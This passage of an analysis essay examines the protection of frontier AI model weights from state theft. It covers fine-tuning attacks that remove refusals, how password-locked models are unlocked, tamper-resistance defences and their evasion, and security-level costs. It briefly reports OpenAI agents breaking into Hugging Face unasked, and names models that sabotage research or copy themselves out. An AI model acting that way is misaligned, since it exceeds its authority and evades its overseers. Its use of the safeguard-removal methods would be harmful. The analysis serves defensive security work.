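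Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Retraining on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may remove some safeguards by accident.

Larger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller experiment, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.93. Hossain and colleagues tried 30 settings for each attack, so an attacker should expect some trial and error.

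The exam requirement matters because careless retraining can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge, which makes it of little use to a spy. Without the requirement, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score got only 18 per cent on the exam, down from 59 per cent.

None of this takes much computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a much longer attack, using 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights, took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100. A frontier model would cost more to retrain because it is much larger. But if 64 B200 chips could do it in a day, the bill would be about $7,700 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, which is within the budget of an OC2 attacker.

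### Passwords inside the model

A developer might try to hide a dangerous ability behind a password, so that a thief gets only a weak model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models of this kind. They trained each one on two sets of examples. In the first, a question x came with an answer from a weak model, W(x). In the second, the same sort of question came with a password p on either side, and with a strong answer, S(x). If f(x, θ) is the answer a model with weights θ gives to the input x, training aims for:

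f(x, θ) ≈ W(x)

f(p + x + p, θ) ≈ S(x)

The password is part of the input, and the weights θ are the same in both lines. Unlike an encryption key, the password isn't needed to read the weights. A thief with a password-locked model therefore has readable weights that already contain whatever the model needs to produce the strong answers.

A long random password would be as hard to guess as an encryption key, but the thief doesn't have to guess it. The thief can instead retrain the model to search for slightly different weights, θ′, for which f(x, θ′) ≈ S(x).

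Retraining can easily unlock abilities hidden behind a password. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues took a programming model with 7 billion weights and trained it to imitate a model with 1 billion unless the prompt included a password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, retraining on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, and sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

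The researchers built these locks to check whether safety testers could find abilities that a model was hiding, not to stop thieves, so a developer might be able to design a tougher one. Retraining also worked less well with poor examples, and the researchers warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. That could help protect a model that is better than any human expert. But in many fields it is much easier to check an answer than to write one, and the researchers found that trial-and-error training could recover most of an ability if the attacker could recognise a good answer and had passable examples to start from.

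#### Licences and chips

A licence check is weaker still if it is in the software that runs the model. That software is separate from the weights, so the thief can delete the check or write a new program without it.

Encrypting the weights with a key that only one chip holds is more secure, but only until someone copies the decrypted weights out of the chip's memory.

A third method makes the calculation depend on the chip. In 2020 Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training image-recognition networks around a secret key stored in hardware, so that the same weights would produce poor results on any other machine. A thief could still read the weights and, with suitable data, try to retrain the network to work without the key.

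#### Code locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also have code locks. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. Later versions, called permissive action links, lock up after a few wrong codes. Designers put them deep inside the weapon, where a thief cannot easily bypass them without damaging a part the weapon needs in order to explode.

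A bomb's code protects it because the lock is built into the bomb. A thief who steals one bomb has only that one to experiment on, and a failed attempt may leave it useless. Someone who steals a password-locked model can make a thousand copies and needs to unlock only one of them. A limit on wrong passwords would have to be in the surrounding software, which the thief controls.

Even a nuclear lock only delays a state with its own weapons laboratory, which could remove the nuclear material and build a new bomb around it. But that work is difficult, dangerous and requires specialists, whereas retraining a small password-locked model takes a few examples and some rented chips. Gekker and colleagues included a tamper-proof module for weights among their priorities. It would be the nearest AI equivalent to a nuclear lock because it would physically join the model to its lock.

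### Training a model to resist retraining

If retraining removes safeguards so easily, a developer can try to make the model itself harder to retrain. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives when someone who holds the weights alters them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during training:

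1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by suppressing what it knows about biological weapons.
2. A program retrains a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In each step it adjusts the weights after looking at a small batch of examples.
3. The program measures how much of the suppressed knowledge the simulated attack has recovered.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the next attack will recover less, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.
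5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 about 750 times, varying the attacks.

If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the θ that minimises

a × average of T(A(θ)) + b × R(θ)

T is low when the attack has failed, R is low when the model's ordinary abilities are intact, and a and b set the balance between the two.

The choice of T made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to produce enormous errors for the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, that is, how evenly the attacked model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

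Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. The figures below are the percentages of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous themselves.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
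|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyber security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biology, the best of the older methods let the attacked model recover to 61.3 per cent on average, so TAR looked like a breakthrough. But it lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, which few companies would accept in a commercial model. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it.

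Later tests of TAR gave worse results. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that found TAR resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its makers had released and found that the defence reduced the worst harm score by only 0.12. The model scored about 18 per cent on their general exam, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model, although some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

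TAR also prepares a model only for attacks that retrain it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, against well-known attacks that involve no retraining. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, such attacks break both defences while leaving the model's abilities intact.

Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but the best result to survive testing by others was several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Even careful inventors have to guess what attackers will do, whereas an attacker can study the finished defence and choose a method it doesn't cover.

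### Leaving dangerous material out

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. A developer could instead remove the dangerous texts from the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model material it never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with several models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. One version of the filter removed all of them, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. A milder version used a small language model to keep some of the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

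The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the older defences in the comparison withstood. Retraining on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the older defences.

These models were small, none was trained as a chatbot, and the main evidence again comes from multiple-choice questions. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. Adding a method that disrupts how the model processes such material internally helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text, which a state could get from a good scientific library.

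Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking is probably difficult to filter out too, because so much of it is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, to preserve more useful material. It uses medical knowledge as its test case. On medicine, its largest models performed like unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power, while filtering whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30. Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but not of more distant subjects.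 Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. But these figures measure how much a model failed to learn, and an attacker might still be able to teach it the missing material quickly.

#### The challenge of October 2026

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from ignorance. Different weights can produce the same answers, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product. The researchers rewrote some of the released models' weights so that the answers stayed the same but the models responded differently to retraining. This took little compute and no extra data. They then retrained the models for 293 steps.

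| Model | Correct on questions used in retraining | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

On the questions used in retraining, the filtered model's disadvantage disappeared. The researchers also rewrote the unfiltered model's weights differently, which made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once they account for this.

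That conclusion seems too strong. New questions better test whether a model has learned the subject, and on those the rewritten filtered model still trailed by six points. With only three runs per model, a gap that small could be chance, but so could part of its apparent narrowing. The attack also ran for only about 3 per cent as many steps as the longest one in *Deep Ignorance*.

The paper's mathematical argument is harder to dismiss. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about a harmful task but can still learn it in a single step. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained without dangerous data will be slow to learn a harmful task, and has to test how the model responds to a capable attacker.

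### Giving the thief false answers

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. Its defence is to make the model then cooperate but give false information. This could work against an amateur who cannot tell a correct laboratory procedure from a wrong one. A state can have specialists check the answers, although this takes time and they may miss some errors.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models falsehoods by adding incorrect biology texts to the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In many cases the false texts even raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general.

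### Whether delay is worth having

Built-in defences work better against attackers who make little effort. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. A carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in the same experiment brought the score below 0.82. Booster might stop an amateur following old instructions, but a state with the resources to steal a frontier model could also try a few more attack settings.

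Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own unprotected model. That limit is sensible for a defence against criminals, but a state with large data centres may exceed it. Such a state may also prefer expensive retraining to starting from nothing, especially if it lacks the developer's data and methods.

Researchers can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to last forever to be useful. If it keeps a thief from using a model's hacking abilities for six months, software companies have six more months to fix flaws while the stolen model loses value.

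The delay a defence provides depends on what the attacker lacks, and the need for computing power alone delays a state very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two chips. To hold out for a month on the same chips, a defence would have to withstand more than 400,000 steps, and a state with 200 chips could in principle run those in about seven hours.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more. They think collecting expert training material could be the real obstacle. The harmless biology, chemistry and cyber material and test questions used in such research reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

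This is a serious obstacle for a small group, but $200,000 is only a fifth of an OC3 operation's budget. A state with a weapons programme presumably has the specialists and documents already, and it might also get some of the material by questioning another model. But it may not be able to buy every kind of expertise quickly. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data affects the success of retraining.

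In a better test, an independent team that knows how the defence works would try to recover the abilities of a defended model of frontier size. The team would need several months, at least $1 million and its own experts, and its success would be measured on practical tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. A second team would do the same with an undefended version. If the defended model took six months longer to restore and was just as useful to honest customers, the delay would be worth paying for. If it took only a week longer, the developer would do better to spend the money on preventing the theft.

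## What defence costs, and how attackers' costs are changing

A developer can encrypt its weights, vet its staff and cap its outgoing traffic, and still lose the weights through something it overlooked. Suppose a state tries all 38 attack vectors on RAND's list, and the developer stops each one 99 per cent of the time. If the defences fail independently, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32 per cent.

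Attackers can also spend far less than defenders. A USB cable sold for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device (RAND, 2024). To keep such cables out, a developer has to search its buildings regularly and control what every visitor and employee brings in.

The attacker's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because most of the 38 vectors only bring an intruder closer to the weights. A theft needs several in a row, and the developer can notice any of them. RAND therefore recommends several layers of security. An attacker with an even chance of getting past each layer would get past four layers about 6 per cent of the time and eight about 0.4 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but one bribed administrator may be able to open several of them.

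### What one more attack costs a state

Security specialists often express the strength of a system as the price of breaking it. RAND gives the example of someone who estimates that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. That may be a fair price for a criminal who uses the flaw once. A state uses its tools again and again, so what matters is the marginal cost, the cost of one more operation:

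marginal cost = v + q × V

Here v is the cost of preparing and running the operation, q is the chance that the operation exposes the tool, and V is what the tool is worth while it stays secret. Suppose an operation costs $20,000 to prepare and run, and has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a zero-day worth $2.5 million, the top market price. The marginal cost is $20,000 plus 1 per cent of $2.5 million, or $45,000, which is less than 2 per cent of the market price. The operating cost and the chance of exposure are assumed figures, but the example shows why a developer can't assume that a $2.5 million flaw is too expensive to use against it.

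States have kept using the same tools for years. RAND cites a Chinese group that obtained an American exploit and used it for at least four years before anyone found out. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and weakened the machines it sold so that they could read customers' messages. RAND estimates that a state with a way to break a basic encryption scheme could easily use it 10,000 times a year, although each use would make discovery more likely.

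States also pay their hackers whether or not those hackers attack a particular company. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Both figures are rough, but if they are close to correct, a state can add an AI company to its list of targets without hiring anyone.

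Attackers gain most from reusing flaws in products that many organisations share. If a developer protects its weights with unusual, purpose-built equipment, a state has to study that equipment and find new flaws that it may never use again, so it pays much closer to the full cost. RAND nevertheless advises organisations with small security budgets against building their own protections, because they would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed. Purpose-built equipment is an advantage only for a developer that can also afford to have experts spend months attacking the equipment before it goes into use.

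### The price of each level

RAND has published no prices for its five security levels, saying only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. The last column below is therefore a judgement based on the measures each level requires.

| Level | Examples of what RAND adds | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Regular updates; two-step login; commercial security products | Ordinary IT spending, much of it included in cloud services |
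| SL2 | Guarded data centres; outside security reviews; rewards for reporting flaws | Qualified security staff available at all times |
| SL3 | Sweeps for hidden devices; decoy systems; an elite outside team hired to attack the company | A larger security team and more restrictions on researchers |
| SL4 | Special hardware for every outside connection; audited hardware; occasional integrity tests of staff | New equipment, slower computing and much less convenience |
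| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection for executives | Special buildings and a large loss of flexibility |

Staffing one security post around the clock takes five people and, at an assumed $300,000 each, costs $1.5 million a year. A two-person rule at SL5 would double that to $3 million. Twenty posts staffed this way would cost $60 million a year, which is a lot for most companies but less than 1 per cent of the price of a $10 billion data centre.

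The computing cost is higher at SL4, where RAND recommends that developers use trusted execution environments. With the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured, a training run that uses $1 billion of chip time would cost another $110 million to $150 million.

Lost research speed is probably the largest expense and certainly the hardest to measure. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on researchers and their computing, and strict security makes them 10 per cent less productive, the loss is $1 billion a year, more than 16 times the cost of the twenty guarded posts. If they become only 1 per cent less productive, the loss is $100 million. The actual loss could be greater, because a company delayed by a few months may lose its lead.

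No published measurement shows which of these figures is more accurate. RAND's experts argued most about the measures at SL4 and SL5, and disagreed widely about how much these would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND does say that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

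### Designs for the highest level

#### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for an SL5 facility. The first version, from March 2026, has about 40 controls, written as additions to a catalogue the American government already uses. It mainly covers things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so a developer would also need many other controls.

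Under this plan, a researcher could reach the protected network only from inside a "Red Zone", a sealed area modelled on the rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence. She would enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, to stop anyone slipping in behind her. The room would normally have no windows, and its walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals. She could not bring a phone. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would always have to be present. The company would rescreen them every 13 months.

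The computers that hold the weights would stand in shielded cabinets, because spies can try to work out what a computer is doing from the radio signals it gives off. The cabinets would weaken these signals by 100 decibels, letting out only a ten-billionth of their power. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the data.

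Developers would have to hold outside data in a separate area while software checked it for material designed to manipulate an AI model. People would then review what the software flagged. If it flagged 0.01 per cent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 75,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work, to read it all. Thiergart and colleagues allow developers to review only a sample. They also concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a capable attacker has produced it.

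They also acknowledge that a private company may be unable to vet its staff well enough without government help, and that even two encryption devices in series may not protect a long-distance connection from a leading state. If these doubts prove justified, a developer could follow the whole standard at great expense and still not reach SL5.

#### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed a narrower design: a secure inference data centre that would run finished models but not train them. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says developers could build one today with proven technology. This is compatible with RAND's 2024 claim that SL5 was unachievable, because a building that runs one fixed model needs far fewer connections, programs and people than a research laboratory.

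The one-way links between its separate parts are called data diodes. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the software at the receiving end cannot send anything back through the fibre.

RAND also wants formal proofs for the most important components. Engineers normally test a component on a sample of inputs, but a component that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to test. A formal proof shows mathematically that a design has a stated property for every input. The proof covers only that property, and it applies to the physical device only if the device matches the design.

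Such proofs take a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years completing one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines. At the seL4 rate, proving a billion lines correct would take more than two million person-years. AI may greatly reduce that work, but for now developers have to keep the components they want to prove correct very small. RAND's design therefore has few features and would suit few customers. The software stays fixed, connections are limited and hardly anyone may go inside.

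#### The NIST draft

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that was open for comments until 25 September, has a broader and less demanding aim. It divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, outside access and management, then lists threats, from insiders to tampered equipment, and suggests remedies. These include checking every user and program continuously, logging questions and answers to detect distillation, and requiring a person to approve critical actions.

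Guo and Tomlinson accept that an AI data centre may serve many customers and connect to outside databases, and they mention limits on traffic in and out only as an option for some high-security sites. They leave buildings, power supply, suppliers and staff to later work, so their draft is not a design for an SL5 data centre. It could still improve security at ordinary data centres, most of which will never reach SL5. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* similarly found that the standards in common use were not designed for AI training.

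Hardware failures could also add to the cost of SL5. Guo and Tomlinson write in the draft that hardware in a very large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly. Replacing a part in a Red Zone takes more than it would in an ordinary building, because the technician needs the highest vetting or a constant escort and the new part needs inspection. The repair may cost little more, but a training run with thousands of chips may stand idle in the meantime.

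### Tens of billions of dollars

In 2025 Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". He proposed that the American government first pay for small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, then build the large facilities with industry.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count. If "tens of billions" means $20 billion to $90 billion, Nevo's programme would cost between 3 and 12 per cent of that. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. By either measure, the industry could afford the programme, especially if it spread the cost over several years.

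But Nevo published no breakdown, so it is unclear what his estimate includes. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is usually for chips and other equipment that the developer would buy anyway. If a $40 billion facility contained $32 billion of such equipment and ordinary construction, the security would cost only $8 billion. If Nevo meant the extra cost of security alone, the whole facility would cost much more. He also left out the continuing cost of slower research, which could exceed construction costs within a few years.

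Timing affects the price too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some have to be included then. A company can hire guards for a finished building, but it can't easily shield the walls or replace hundreds of thousands of chips. The SL5 task force wants developers to prepare in advance so that they can switch to full SL5 soon after deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, and the draft standard says six. Developers could then postpone most of the loss in research speed until they had a model worth protecting at that level, but they would still have to do the construction in advance.

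### Where developers stand

No frontier developer has shown publicly that it could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that current best practice among these companies falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any of them reaches it. Security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but this did not commit their companies to following it.

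The companies' formal commitments are more modest. Anthropic's May 2025 measures focus on non-state attackers and correspond roughly to protection up to OC3. That year, Nevo complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He did not mention that DeepMind's framework recommended higher levels, up to SL4, for models that could automate AI research.

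These policies keep changing, sometimes towards less security. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's position is understandable, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes the lead. But this kind of race helps states that want to steal models, because no company wants to be the only one to slow its research for the sake of security.

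What developers actually do is harder to establish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most may already be taking the lower-level measures RAND recommends for protecting research ideas. But *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, claims that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects this to become rarer. The talk does not name the companies. If the claim is true of frontier models, their developers do not even meet SL2.

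Outside assessments of data centres are also pessimistic. IAPS concludes that new data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and that many will be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. An earlier report reached the sweeping conclusion in TIME's headline, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. But "vulnerable" can cover anything from a data centre that is easy to steal from to one that would take a billion-dollar operation to breach, and outsiders rarely get to test a developer's best defences. Developers mostly don't publish the results of independent tests, though they could.

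### AI that attacks

All these estimates assume that attackers' abilities stay roughly the same, but AI is reducing the human work needed for an attack. The UK AI Security Institute measures this with hacking tasks, rated by how long they would take a human expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026 it had revised that estimate to less than five months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. Over a year, doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long, compared with 5.3 times for doubling every five months.

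The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and takes an expert about two working days. With a fixed budget of tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April, with a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

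That range had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A spy trying to steal weights has to stay hidden for weeks or months, so a noisy attack that succeeds in three attempts out of ten may be useless against a well-monitored developer. However, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone asking them to.

AI probably helps weak attackers more than strong ones. It gives an amateur skills that used to take years to learn, while a leading state already has those skills and can mainly use AI to run more operations. Suppose an OC4 operation costs $10 million, including $8 million for skilled work, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 80 per cent. The operation then costs $3.6 million, and a state that could afford 100 a year can afford nearly 280. AI helps much less with an OC5 operation that depends on recruiting an employee or tampering with a chip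 in a factory.

### AI that repairs

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a competition in which automated systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. The average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

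Later results came from ordinary software. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and in April a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic said Mythos had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that cost less than $20,000. That is near the bottom of the price range for a single zero-day on the open market.

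After a flaw is found, someone has to check that it is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group for AI regulation, Anthropic was paying professional security contractors to validate every bug report from its Mythos model. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. Repairs can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated.

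Guo and Tomlinson report that attackers now exploit published flaws much sooner. They write that the average delay has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018, but they don't say whether they mean 1,000 days or a factor of 1,000, so the figure is of little use. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before AI models could do much hacking, so AI cannot be the main cause.

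### Why the balance is unsettled

AI could raise an attacking state's costs by shortening the time its hacking tools remain usable. Suppose the state buys a zero-day for $2.5 million and uses it ten times a year. If the flaw stays secret for five years, the median in RAND's earlier study, the purchase price comes to $50,000 per operation. If defenders' AI finds the flaw after six months, the state gets only five uses, and the price rises to $500,000 per operation. But the state can also use AI to find flaws. If that reduces the cost of finding a new one from $2.5 million to $250,000, the price per operation falls back to $50,000.

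The outcome also depends on how many flaws the software around the weights contains. If the number is limited, a developer could eventually find and repair nearly all of them, and a small, stable system would become very hard to hack. But the search would never end if new code added flaws as fast as AI removed the old ones. AI companies are at a disadvantage because they constantly change their software and increasingly let AI write it.

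Nevo expects attackers to benefit first from new tools because they can use them immediately, while defenders often need evaluations and approvals before installing anything. This argument is good for hospitals and power companies but weaker for AI developers, who get the newest models first and can use them to search their own code for flaws before release. AI developers still depend on chip makers, cloud companies and other suppliers, who may move more slowly. Some flaws cannot be repaired, such as those in the memory encryption of Intel's existing processors.

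Using AI for defence also creates new risks. An agent that repairs a developer's code needs access to that code and perhaps to the servers that hold the weights. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count AI agents among the possible insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. If a developer replaces a hundred engineers with agents, a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to bribe, but the developer also has to stop anyone from manipulating the agents, which may all share the same weakness.

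Better measurements could settle some of this. The UK institute could add defenders who also use AI to its simulated networks, and count how often the attacker still gets through unnoticed. Researchers could use flaws from 2026 to repeat RAND's study of how long zero-days stay secret. If that time has fallen from years to months while the price of new flaws has held steady, defenders are gaining. Until someone publishes such results, a developer planning a building to open in 2029 has to guess how strong attackers will be then.

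## Whether keeping other states out is worth the price

A developer that cannot predict how strong its attackers will be can still work out how much protection is worth buying. Extra security pays if

(p0 − p1) × L > C

Extra security is worth buying if it costs less than the expected saving, which is the reduction in the chance that a state steals the model multiplied by the loss a theft would cause. Suppose the security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, and a theft would cost the developer $10 billion. The expected saving is 0.4 × $10 billion, so the developer should spend at most $4 billion on the security, including the cost of slower research.

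The numbers are invented, but the formula helps show why people disagree. Someone who thinks a determined state will get in anyway expects p1 to be nearly as high as p0. If the security cuts the chance of theft only to 45 per cent, it is worth no more than $500 million. Someone who thinks rivals will soon have equally good models expects L to be small.

### A lead of four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Once anyone can download an equally good model, a stolen one gives the thief little commercial advantage. Suppose the $10 billion loss shrinks steadily to nothing over those four months:

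| Age of the model when stolen | Loss | Most the same security is worth |
|---|---|---|
| New | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 month | $7.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 months | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 months | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 4 months or more | Nothing | Nothing |

If the theft is equally likely at any time in the model's first year, the average loss is about $1.7 billion, and the security is worth only about $670 million.

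That is probably too low, because developers use some models internally for months before releasing them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that these models are the most worth stealing, especially those that help with AI research. A state that stole a model six months before its release would have it about ten months before an open-weight equivalent appeared. The cost of security is also spread over several generations of models, since the same well-guarded building can protect them all.

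The gap may be only four months partly because closed models are poorly protected. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens Chinese companies' development times, and several of those companies publish their models' weights. If closed models were harder to copy, open-weight models might be further behind, and a state would then gain more from stealing a closed model.

### Harm to everyone else

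The calculation so far includes only the developer's loss. If a thief uses the model to attack hospitals or power stations, other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a theft costs the developer $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. The same security is then worth $16 billion to society, but a company that considers only its own loss will spend no more than $4 billion on it. Even a 1 per cent chance that the theft contributes to a $1 trillion disaster adds another $10 billion to the expected loss.

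Some of this harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, does not shrink as the model ages. Preventing the theft of a model that can give this help becomes pointless only when the thief could get the same help elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model whose developer did not filter its training data.

Companies have little reason to pay for protecting other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that the public may never learn of a hack. The company then faces no consequences, although its users and its country's security may suffer.

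Competition makes this worse. Suppose better security would leave each of two companies $1 billion better off, but investing in it slows a company down, and a company that slows down alone loses $2 billion of business to the other. If both invest, each gains $1 billion. If only one invests, it ends up $1 billion worse off and its rival gains $2 billion. Each company therefore does better by not investing, whatever the other does, so neither invests and both miss the $1 billion gain. A rule requiring both to invest would solve this.

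Public money could also help. Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants governments and philanthropists to pay for things that every developer can use, such as better confidential computing and free software that lets staff run and retrain a model without being able to copy it.

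Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should subsidise some of the world's richest companies. One answer is to split the bill according to who benefits. On the figures above, the developer would pay up to $4 billion and the public up to $12 billion, and the public should get outside inspections in return.

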